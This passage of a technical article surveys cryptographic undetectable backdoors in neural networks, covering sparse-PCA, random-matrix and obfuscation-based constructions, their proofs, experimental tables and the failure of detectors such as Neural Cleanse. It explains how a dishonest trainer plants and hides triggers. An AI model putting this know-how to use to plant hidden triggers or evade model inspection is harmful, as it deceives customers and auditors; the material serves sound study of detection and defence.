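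Planted clique also can't guarantee a negligible advantage. A clique of 200 among a million nodes adds about 10,000 edges, while the total varies by about 350,000 from graph to graph. Guessing "planted" whenever the total is above average therefore gives an advantage of about 1%. For backdoors based on this problem, the advantage can at best tend to zero as the network grows.

In late November 2026, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for attacking module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the attack and that it only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The lattice backdoor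 relies on lattices without the extra structure, so the results don't directly apply to it. Neither of the 2026 backdoor papers discussed below reports a faster attack on planted clique or sparse PCA.

### The random ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues' clean training algorithm draws m Gaussian weight vectors g and never changes them. Each feature is max(0, ⟨g, x⟩). The network averages the features and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, the only number the trainer fits to data.

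The dishonest trainer instead draws the weight vectors from the sparse PCA distribution and keeps the hidden direction v as the backdoor key. The average feature is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ⟨g, x⟩ across the features. Adding λv to an input, for some number λ, raises this average by increasing σ. For a typical input of length 1, σ is close to 1 and the average is about 0.40. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 2, adding λv raises σ² from about 1 to 1 + 2² × 1.5 = 7, and the average rises to about 1.06. If τ lies between these two averages, the output changes from −1 to +1, but the backdoor cannot change an output from +1 to −1.

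The proof of undetectability uses the earlier table argument, with sparse PCA as the table problem. As with the lattice backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can work out the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that they made no effort to optimise this construction, and it is weak as a backdoor. In a clean network, the average feature is about 0.4 times the length of the input, whatever the input contains. Their analysis assumes that all natural inputs have length 1, so with 10,000 features the average is about 0.40 for every input, give or take 0.006, which leaves the network almost no basis for classifying them. An outsider can also raise the average to the same 1.06 as the key-holder by multiplying an input by 2.65, which moves the input by 1.65, compared with the key-holder's 2.

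A customer could prevent this by rescaling every input to length 1. But someone who has the weights can still compute the direction with the most variance. In the example above, the variance in that direction is about 4 by chance, compared with 1.5 along v, so pointing an input that way raises the average more than the key does. This is hard to avoid, because if the planted direction had more variance than any chance direction, standard PCA would reveal it. The key's remaining advantage is that it changes only 20 coordinates, whereas using the chance direction changes nearly all 10,000.

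The sketch also keeps θ constant as the network grows, but θ has to tend to zero for the backdoor to be undetectable. An inspector can add up the squares of all the weights, and the total will tend to be slightly higher in a backdoored network. In the example, this test has an advantage of about 14%, which doesn't shrink if d and m grow together.

### Why the proof fails for trained weights

The table argument works only if the clean layer is pure noise. A trained network has no such layer, and its weights follow no known distribution that could serve as a baseline instead.

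Changing the weights of a trained network may also damage what it has learned, whereas the trainer can replace all of a random layer because it contains no knowledge. In a deep network, the effect of the key has to pass through several layers to reach the output, and each layer could weaken it.

### A clean baseline made with noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton, creates the missing baseline. Its attack, called Sparse Backdoor, starts from an honestly trained image classifier. The classifier's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the fully connected layers at the end turn that list into a score for each class. The attack alters only the fully connected layers.

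The team compares two altered versions of the classifier:

- In the clean reference model, they add Gaussian noise, which they call dither, to some of the weights.
- In the backdoored model, they add the same kind of noise plus random multiples of a hidden sparse direction.

An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from either model, leaving pure noise in one case and noise with a hidden sparse direction in the other. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem. The trigger is a faint pattern that moves the encoder's output along the hidden direction. The altered weights amplify this movement enough to give the attacker's chosen class the highest score.

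The theorem states that if sparse PCA is hard, every efficient distinguisher's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. The team acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker than one of negligible advantage.

This argument works only if the noisy reference is a fair baseline. The team argues that it is, because the dither is too small to change the classifier's decisions. A decision stays the same if the dither moves every score by less than half the top class's lead. A detector that flags the reference model would therefore be flagging a harmless classifier. In tests, the reference and the original agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images, and triggers worked about equally rarely on both.

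*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that ordinary training doesn't produce weights like those of the reference model. This is a serious problem for the claim of undetectability. A detector that flags every model with added dither has no advantage in the team's game, because it flags both the backdoored model and the reference model. But it would catch every backdoored model, and its only false alarms would be on clean models with dither, which honest suppliers have little reason to distribute. If the original model is public, an inspector can find the dither by comparing the two files. The theorem shows that an inspector can't tell whether the dither hides a backdoor, but a cautious bank can refuse any model with unexplained dither.

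Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many recent networks use other kinds. This objection applies more to the proof that the trigger's signal gets through the layers than to the proof of undetectability, which concerns only the weights.

The proof also has gaps. The reduction treats the random multiples as independent, but the attack gives the largest one to the target class. With several layers, the hidden direction in one layer depends on the random numbers used in the previous layer. The team argues that an inspector couldn't recover those numbers, but this doesn't show that a detector couldn't exploit the dependence. The experiments use a variant in which the direction comes from optimising the trigger rather than a random choice.

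### What the experiments measured

The team tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs. Fine-tuning made 20 passes through a few hundred clean images.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
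|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Small network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
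| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack worked best on the ViT, where it lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On traffic signs, its success rate varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in some cases and almost none in others. Because it restored accuracy quickly in both, a customer could conclude that the model was fine even when the backdoor remained.

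The accuracy figures count against the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 reference models scored 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones scored 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). An inspector who flagged every such model below 85% would catch most of the backdoored ones and flag almost no clean ones. Measuring accuracy is a very simple test, and if the theorem applied at these sizes, no efficient test could separate the two groups this well.

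The discrepancy comes from the attack's parameters. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the altered layer has 512 inputs, k is 22, and the attack changes ten columns of weights, one per class. The theorem requires θ to be far below k√(log d / t), which is about 17 here. The team reports that θ was at least 419k, or about 9,200, more than 500 times the limit. θ was also far above the limits for the other two architectures.

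An inspector with the original weights could easily detect the backdoor at these settings. In units of the dither's variance, the dither adds a squared length of about 512 to each column, while the backdoor adds about 9,200 on average, all along the same line. The changes to the ten columns would therefore be nearly parallel, which a single PCA of the changes would show.

The team argues that the settings are compatible with the theorem because θ doesn't grow faster than k from one architecture to the next. But with ten columns, the theorem covers a ratio of 419 only if √(log d / 10) is well above 419, which would take a layer with more than 10^760,000 inputs. The experiments show that the attack works, but they test a version that the theorem doesn't cover.

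The team also ran three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change to the input that pushes images into one class. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal representations, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, which the team describes as close to random guessing.

Across all settings combined, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 clean ones, so it did not distinguish between them. FeatureRE flagged nearly all or none of the models in each setting, whether or not they had a backdoor. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and only 15 clean ones, which suggests that it detected some difference between them. None of the three detectors checks for a direction with unusual variance in the weights, so these tests provide little evidence about the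 property that the theorem concerns.

### Amplifying a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, observe that a classifier must already contain directions that separate its classes. For example, if a network can tell deer from horses, some direction in its internal representation leads from deer to horses. Their attack strengthens such a direction instead of adding a random one.

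They find the direction by fitting a linear classifier to the network's internal responses to images of the two classes, and keep only the direction's largest entries. They then increase the variance of one layer's weights along this direction and merge that layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the standard architecture. They use optimisation to find a trigger that moves images of the source class along the direction until the network assigns them to the target class.

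Their clean baseline is whatever ordinary training produces, which is what a customer would care about. The distribution of those weights is unknown, so they have no reduction and no proof. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can distinguish backdoored weights from clean ones. As support, they point out that trained weights already have a few directions with unusually high variance, so an inspector who finds one can't tell whether training or an attacker put it there. They don't know how small the added variance must be for the conjecture to hold.

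They tested ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, in 16 combinations of network, data set and class pair. The trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 3 points for the ViT and up to 9 for ResNet-18.

They also applied each trigger to the clean network to see how much the backdoor adds. They then tried three defences: pruning (deleting weights), clipping (limiting their size) and adding noise, allowing each to reduce accuracy by at most about 5%. The table shows how often the trigger succeeded for five of the 16 combinations.

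| Network and images | Class change | Clean network | Backdoored network | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood cells | Erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18, tissue | Lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| ViT, blood cells | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
| ViT, blood cells | Lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
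| ViT, tissue | Adipose to background | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor's contribution varies widely. Turning basophils into eosinophils on the ViT was impossible without it, whereas turning adipose tissue into background worked 96% of the time on the clean network, so a backdoor could add little. The comparison probably overstates the backdoor's contribution, because each trigger was optimised for the backdoored network. A trigger optimised for the clean network might work better there.

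Eggen and colleagues' conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable is too strong for some class pairs. Clipping reduced the trigger's success rate to 54% for erythroblasts, compared with 49% on a network with no backdoor, and from 88% to 35% for lymphocytes in tissue, compared with 27%. In these cases clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect, and the trigger then worked mainly as an ordinary adversarial example.

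Neural Cleanse didn't reliably identify the target class in any of the 16 combinations. This isn't surprising, because it looks for triggers that work on images of every class, whereas this backdoor targets one source class. Another detector, SmoothInv, reconstructs a trigger from a single image. It found effective triggers for many classes, including ones that the attacker hadn't targeted, so it couldn't identify the target class either.

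The key is also hard to keep secret. Anyone with the model and images of the two classes can fit a similar linear classifier, so Eggen and colleagues assume that an inspector can estimate the hidden direction. An outsider could then optimise a trigger the same way the attacker does.

Their conjecture also covers a weaker inspector than Goldwasser and colleagues' definition does. It assumes that the customer can't train clean models for comparison, whereas a distinguisher in the original game can run the honest training algorithm as often as its time limit allows. An auditor who could train clean networks might measure how strongly they respond along the estimated direction and check whether the suspect network responds differently. This would take little compute in these experiments, because training consisted of five passes over a small data set, starting from standard pre-trained weights.

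## A statistically undetectable backdoor in deep networks with a random first layer

The lattice backdoor hides its key well, but outsiders without the key can do better than the key-holder. Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that avoids this problem and works in networks of any depth. They prove that it is hard to detect and that outsiders can't match the key-holder. But its adversarial examples are invariance-based, so the key-holder makes a larger change to the input that leaves the output almost the same. Cryptographers call two inputs with the same or nearly the same output a collision.

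### Three constraints on the network

The construction applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. It turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m, of outputs.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two outputs of the first layer are a distance r apart, the final outputs are between αr and βr apart, where α and β are fixed positive numbers.
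- The inputs are whole numbers between −B and B.

Images meet the last condition easily, because most image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that text is discrete too, but the key adds or subtracts 1 at every position of the input, which usually won't turn an encoded sentence into another valid one.

Random first layers have long been used to compress data with little computation, but most deep networks train their first layer along with the rest.

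The condition on distances is the most restrictive. It ensures that any collision in the final output is already a collision in the first layer, where the proof can handle it. Ordinary ReLU units violate the condition because they turn every negative number into 0, but leaky ReLU units satisfy it because they multiply negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead. The condition also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer maps some different inputs to the same output. This rules out typical classifiers, which end by reducing hundreds of numbers to one score per class. The theorem therefore applies mainly to embedding models, which turn each image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists.

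### Planting the key

The dishonest trainer follows the honest procedure except when drawing the matrix:

1. Draw the key z, a list of n random signs (+1 or −1).
2. For each row of A, draw a random target very close to zero.
3. Fill the row with Gaussian numbers, then add whatever multiple of z makes the row's inner product with z equal the target.
4. Train the later layers as usual.

Suppose n is 4, the key is (1, −1, 1, 1), and a row starts as (0.9, −0.3, −1.2, 0.8). Its inner product with the key is 0.8. If the target is 0, the trainer subtracts 0.2 times the key, which gives (0.7, −0.1, −1.4, 0.6). In a row of 784 numbers, the inner product is typically about 28 before the correction, but correcting it changes each number by only about 0.04.

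The targets lie between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is a small number that the trainer chooses. To use the backdoor, the key-holder adds z to an input x. This changes the first layer's output from Ax to Ax + Az, where every entry of Az is at most κ√n in size. Without the backdoor, the entries would typically be about √n in size. The same key works on every input, and so do small multiples of it. As with the lattice backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the key.

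### Why the matrix still looks random

An honest matrix also has solutions, meaning sign vectors that it sends this close to zero by chance. If one matrix has twice as many solutions as another, twice as many keys lead to it, so the dishonest trainer favours it by a factor of two compared with an honest trainer. The backdoored matrices therefore follow the Gaussian distribution reweighted by the number of solutions.

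If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the reweighting would have no effect and the backdoor would be perfectly hidden. This is true of Dual EC, where every possible Q has exactly one matching d. For random real matrices the number of solutions varies, so Bogdanov and colleagues have to show that it is rarely far from its average.

A given sign vector passes the test for one row with probability about 0.8κ. With 2ⁿ sign vectors and m rows, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ. To keep this above 1, κ must be at least about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). With a much smaller κ, honest matrices would almost never have a solution, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by searching for one.

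The variation in the number of solutions depends on how much one sign vector being a solution raises the chance that another is too. Two random sign vectors agree in about half their positions, so their inner products with a row are almost independent. The small remaining correlation raises the chance by a factor of about 1 + 1/(2n) per row on average, or 1 + m/(2n) over all m rows. The number of solutions therefore typically varies by a fraction √(m/(2n)) of its average, which is 0.7% for a million inputs and a hundred outputs. Nearly identical sign vectors are much more strongly correlated, but such pairs are too rare to affect this estimate much.

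This is why the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The later layers can't increase it, because both trainers compute them from the matrix in the same way.

Summing the squares of all the weights is a simple test that comes close to this limit. Correcting a row nearly removes its component along z, which lowers the row's expected sum of squares from n to about n − 1. For a matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns, the total averages 200,704 if the trainer is honest and about 200,448 if not, with a standard deviation of about 634. An inspector who guesses from this total has an advantage of about 16% and is right 58% of the time. With 100 independently trained models from the same supplier, the gap between the averages grows to four standard deviations, so the inspector would nearly always be right.

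The trainer could evade this test by multiplying every weight by 1 + 1/(2n), which restores the expected total and barely changes Az. But there is no proof that the remaining advantage would be negligible, as the standard cryptographic definition requires.

### Looking for collisions without the key

To find a collision, an outsider must find two inputs whose difference x satisfies Ax ≈ 0. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random projections approximately preserve the lengths of any fixed, moderately sized set of vectors. But this guarantee doesn't cover vectors that someone chose after seeing the matrix.

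Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, studied what happens when an attacker sees the matrix A before choosing the input x. Because A has more columns than rows, the attacker can use basic linear algebra to find a nonzero x with Ax = 0. Requiring the entries of x to be small whole numbers stops the attacker from simply rescaling this solution to fit. With only a size limit, the attacker could shrink x, and with only a whole-number requirement, the attacker could scale x up until rounding it made almost no relative difference.

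Good collisions still exist, but they seem hard to find. For a random matrix A, Ax is typically about √m times as long as x. The best choice of x reduces this ratio to about (2B + 1)^(−n/m) of its typical value, while the best known efficient algorithms reduce it to about √(m/n)/B, ignoring constants. For B = 1 and n = 10m, these fractions are roughly 1/59,000 and a third.

The case of a single row is a classic puzzle called number balancing. Given n random numbers, put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is as close to zero as possible. (Some versions also allow leaving numbers out.) Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp's method from 1982 repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. From 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it produces 6, 5, 4 and 1, then 4, 1 and 1, then 3 and 1, and finally 2, although the best answer is 0 because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. For n random numbers,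 the best total is around 2⁻ⁿ, while Karmarkar and Karp's method gets to about 2^(−log² n), ignoring constants in the exponent.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no polynomial-time method can do much better than this if lattice problems are as hard as researchers believe. Their bound is slightly weaker than 2^(−log³ n). With base-2 logarithms, log³ n is already about a thousand for a thousand numbers, so the bound excludes achievable totals only for larger n.

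### From a collision to a lattice problem

For matrices with many rows, the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues connects collisions to CLWE, the problem behind the lattice backdoor. Suppose an outsider can find small whole numbers x with Ax ≈ 0. The columns of A serve as the CLWE vectors, and the number paired with each is either noise or the fractional part of a slightly noisy inner product with the secret. To find out which, the outsider multiplies each number by the matching entry of x and adds up the results:

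- If the numbers are noise, the fractional part of the total is uniformly random.
- If they come from the secret, the total differs from a whole number only by the secret's inner product with Ax plus some small errors, so it lies close to a whole number.

This needs both restrictions on the inputs. Whole-number entries ensure that the parts dropped when taking fractional parts add up to a whole number, and small entries keep the errors from growing too large.

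The lattice proof rules out only collisions about √m times tighter than those known algorithms find. Bogdanov and colleagues give separate evidence that those algorithms are nearly optimal. They show that good solutions are arranged in a way that defeats a broad class of algorithms, including those that must choose each entry of x before reading the next column.

These results concern honest matrices, but the outsider faces a backdoored one. The 2026 proof relates the two cases using Rényi divergence, a stricter measure than total variation distance. Total variation distance alone isn't enough because, at a distance of 0.1, an outsider could in principle succeed on 5% of backdoored models and never on honest ones. The proof shows that an outsider who succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices must succeed with probability of nearly p² on honest ones. A 5% success rate on backdoored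 matrices would imply a rate of about 0.25% on honest ones, which would still contradict the lattice assumption.

### The strength of the backdoor

For a model M, backdoor strength is the following ratio:

strength = (smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can achieve with x′ ≠ x) ÷ (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x).

The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean distance. The key-holder's collisions are at most about β√(mn)·2^(−n/m) apart, since Az has m entries of at most κ√n each and the later layers stretch distances by at most β. An efficient outsider can't get below about α/m^ε, where ε is any fixed positive number. (Theorem 5 in the paper gives both distances without a factor of √n that the argument requires, but the error cancels in the ratio.)

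Theorem 7 applies this to networks with d layers and leaky ReLU units. If s is the slope for negative numbers, the strength is at least a constant times

s^d · 2^(n/m) ÷ (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · c^(d−1)).

Here c limits how unevenly each later layer's weights can stretch different directions. It is 1 if they stretch all directions equally. The theorem requires m to grow more slowly than n, but at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

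In this formula, the guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. For a network with 10,000 inputs, 100 first-layer outputs, ten layers and a slope of 0.01, the term 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, but the slopes reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰. If c is 1, the guaranteed strength is about 10 million, ignoring constants and ε. If c is 10, it falls to about 0.01, which is worthless.

### Boots and sign vectors

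Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. Their embedding model has a frozen first layer that turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and they added a training penalty to keep the later layers from distorting distances too much. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. This shows that a network can meet the three constraints and still learn something useful.

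To make the change larger, they added a multiple of the key to each image. They first made the images greyer so that no pixel would go out of range, and this greying lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

They also tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single random layer with 100 inputs. They planted a key and ran three algorithms:

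- The first picks the shortest column of A, which amounts to changing one pixel.
- The running-total algorithm goes through the columns in order, adding or subtracting each one to keep the total short.
- The rounding algorithm finds a vector with Ax = 0 and keeps only the signs of its entries.

The table shows the length of Az for the planted key and for each algorithm's solution. The figures for the running-total and rounding algorithms are the best of 100 runs.

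| Outputs m | Planted key | Shortest column | Running total | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

A random column of ten Gaussian numbers would almost never be as short as 0.14, so these lengths appear to be divided by √n and by the length of the solution. On this scale, the key does roughly 200 to 400 million times better than the best algorithm.

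### How far the theorem covers the tests

That huge ratio comes from a value of κ that the theorem doesn't allow. With 10 outputs and 100 inputs, κ must be at least about 0.001, but the planted values correspond to a κ of about 10⁻⁹. The expected number of sign vectors this good in an honest matrix is about 10⁻⁶¹, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor with near certainty. At the smallest κ the theorem allows, the key would do only about 100 times better than the running-total algorithm.

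Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable when κ is very small. They suggest that it may still be computationally undetectable, meaning that no test can detect it in a reasonable time, but they leave this question open.

Their evidence for it is thin. They ran LLL, a 1982 algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on layers with up to 50 inputs and used the results to judge how small κ could safely be. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan describe stronger methods that find shorter vectors but take longer to run, and the tests don't include these methods. Researchers have used such methods to solve public shortest-vector challenges in well over 100 dimensions, so they might recover the planted keys here. In a statistical test for bell-curve shape, every row of one backdoored matrix had a p-value above 0.1. A matrix with 30 rows and no backdoor would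 meet this standard only about 4% of the time, and the test isn't designed to find a hidden direction.

The next table shows the theory's results at several sizes. The guaranteed strength is 2^(n/m)/√(mn), ignoring constants, ε and the later layers. The last column gives the advantage of the sum-of-squares test.

| First layer (m × n) | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Guaranteed strength | Test advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
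| 256 × 784 (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.57 | 8 | 0.02 | 16% |
| 28 × 784 | 0.19 | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁶ | 5% |
| 10 × 100 (collision test) | 0.32 | 1,024 | 32 | 9% |
| 768 × 150,528 | 0.07 | 10⁵⁹ | 10⁵⁵ | 2% |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for the Fashion-MNIST network. At the smallest κ it allows, adding the key would move the first layer's output by about 39. An outsider who changes one pixel by one brightness level moves the output by only about 16, so they find a tighter collision without the key. A smaller κ would help the key-holder but give up the statistical guarantee. The lattice proofs don't help much here, because Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's reduction doesn't cover matrices whose two dimensions grow in proportion.

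Compressing the images to 28 numbers instead of 256 would make the guarantee meaningful, but the later layers would get much less information. Larger images make this trade-off easier. In *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan gives the example of vision transformers that turn a 224 × 224 colour image into 768 numbers. The last row of the table uses these dimensions, although real vision transformers don't compress images with a single random layer. The strength of 10⁵⁵ also assumes extremely precise arithmetic. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so rounding errors would be much larger than such tiny distances and would greatly reduce the key-holder's advantage.

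Training the first layer would weaken this backdoor more gradually than the lattice one. If every weight in the 10 × 100 example changed randomly by 0.01, the planted key would still do about ten times better than the running-total algorithm. Random changes are only a rough guide to real training, and no proof covers a trained first layer.

### What the key-holder can do with a collision

The key keeps the model's output the same, so it would not help Snoogle's customers get their loans approved. It could be more useful against systems that compare items by their embeddings. Vaikuntanathan illustrates the danger with NeuralHash, which Apple proposed in 2021 for comparing photos on a phone with a database. An attacker who can create collisions could frame somebody by making an unrelated photo match a database entry.

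He overstates what the key does when he describes the backdoor as producing unrelated images with very close embeddings. The two images always differ by a multiple of the same random pattern of signs. Adding the key once changes each pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, and a good embedding should barely change anyway. Adding it 100 times makes the image look covered in heavy static. The proof of undetectability requires a random key, so the trainer can't choose one that turns a particular holiday photo into a particular database entry.

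The guarantee against outsiders also doesn't extend to ordinary classifiers. If a classifier's last layer reduces the embedding to ten scores, the key-holder's collisions still work, but the layer creates new collisions that outsiders may be able to find. Many collisions are harmless in a classifier because it is supposed to give all boots the same label. Vaikuntanathan lists as an open problem whether classifiers can have white-box undetectable backdoors that give the key-holder a real advantage.

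### Proving who trained a model

The key could also be used honestly, as evidence of who trained a model. The trainer plants z and keeps it secret. If somebody later disputes the model's origin, the trainer reveals z, and a judge uses two queries to check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an all-zeros input. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently find an input that passes, even with all the weights. Unlike the signature-based watermark described earlier, this one has no separate verifier that a thief could delete.

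Revealing z lets anyone who sees it make the same claim, so the simple version works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that they know a suitable z without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical because the check is so simple, although zero-knowledge proofs are often slow.

The guarantee covers only the model as the trainer released it. A thief who has the weights can draw a new key and apply the same row correction to the first layer. With 784 inputs, this typically changes each of the layer's outputs by about 4% of its usual size, so the model should work almost as well as before. The copy would then pass the check with the thief's key. To settle the dispute, the real trainer would need to show that the original model existed first, for example with a dated public record of its weights.

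## Backdoors hidden by program obfuscation, and backdoors in language models

The lattice, sparse-PCA and random-matrix backdoors all hide a secret among numbers that look random, so each needs a network that contains random numbers. A backdoor can also be hidden by program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can follow how it works. If trainers normally obfuscate their networks before delivering them, a dishonest trainer can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in almost any classifier.

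### What an obfuscator guarantees

Ideally, someone inspecting an obfuscated program would learn nothing beyond what they could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Under iO, if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage at telling their obfuscated versions apart. The obfuscator must also run in polynomial time and leave the circuit's outputs unchanged.

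For example, one circuit might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. If they have the same size, nobody can tell after obfuscation which formula the programmer used. An obfuscator with unlimited time could easily achieve this by going through all circuits of that size in a fixed order and outputting the first one that computes the right function, so both originals would become the same circuit. The difficulty is doing something similar quickly.

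The guarantee doesn't directly cover two circuits that give different outputs, even if they differ on only one input. This is a problem for anyone who wants to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network has to differ from the clean one on triggered inputs.

### What iO rests on and what it costs

Early iO schemes relied on new assumptions that their designers had introduced for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that uses only problems cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. It needs four assumptions:

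- Learning With Errors, the lattice problem that can also support the random Fourier feature backdoor, is hard.
- It is hard to solve linear equations modulo a large prime when a small random fraction of the answers are wrong.
- A relative of the discrete logarithm problem is hard in certain pairs of elliptic-curve groups.
- Some pseudorandom generator is so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

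The construction assumes these problems are hard even for attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, which is a stronger assumption than most cryptography requires. A large quantum computer would break the third assumption because it could compute discrete logarithms, a weakness the lattice backdoor doesn't have.

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that iO constructions were still far from practical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* made the same judgement two months earlier. Neural networks are especially hard to obfuscate because their circuits are so large. The image classifier ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image. If each takes a few hundred logic gates, the circuit has roughly half a trillion gates even before obfuscation enlarges it.

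### Faking accuracy on new data

In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) had already used iO to disguise a bad model. They asked whether a company could release a model that fits its published training data but is useless on anything else, without anyone being able to tell. Fresh data would expose the fraud, so they assume that testers can recognise valid inputs but can't produce new ones. In one of their examples, a drug company publishes a model for choosing between two treatments. A doctor who doubts the model is in a similar position to these testers, because checking it would take another clinical trial.

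In this construction, every valid input contains a digital signature, and the trainer releases an obfuscated program. The honest version gives the right answer on every valid input. The dishonest version is right on the training examples but on only half of all valid inputs, no better than guessing. The two versions behave differently only on inputs whose signatures the tester has never seen. A tester who could tell the versions apart could use the same method to work out an unseen signature one bit at a time, by testing obfuscated programs whose behaviour depends on a single bit of it.

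A second result needs no unproved assumption, but it requires the trainer to have more computing time than the tester. The correct labels are bits of a long string that looks random to anyone with the tester's time limit. A dishonest trainer keeps the bits that the training examples reveal and scrambles the rest. Whatever fixed power of n limits the tester's running time, there is a learning task where this works.

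Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored model, unlike the fake in this construction, remains accurate on nearly all inputs. A bank could detect the fake by measuring its accuracy on the bank's own loan records, but that test wouldn't reveal a backdoor. They also object that an obfuscated program doesn't look like anything ordinary training produces.

### A trigger that could have no key

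Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use iO to hide a backdoor in a classifier. Their dishonest trainer works in five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, which takes each input number as a string of binary digits.
3. Add a trigger check that overrides the output when it passes.
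4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert the result back into a neural network.

The honest trainer does the same but skips step 3.

The trigger check reads the lowest binary digits of the input, where changes are hardest to notice, and treats some of them as a seed and the rest as a signature. The seed goes into a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches, say, 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. The trainer has picked a secret seed s and stored G(s) in the circuit. The check passes if G's output matches the stored string and the signature is valid for the higher digits of the input. The model then gives the answer the trainer chose in advance, such as "approve".

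A signature check alone would keep outsiders from triggering the backdoor, but the proof couldn't use iO to show that the backdoor is hidden. Valid signatures always exist, even if nobody can find them, so a circuit with a signature check always computes a different function from the clean one. The generator solves this because the trainer could replace G(s) with a string that no seed produces. The check would then never pass, and the circuit would compute the same function as the clean one.

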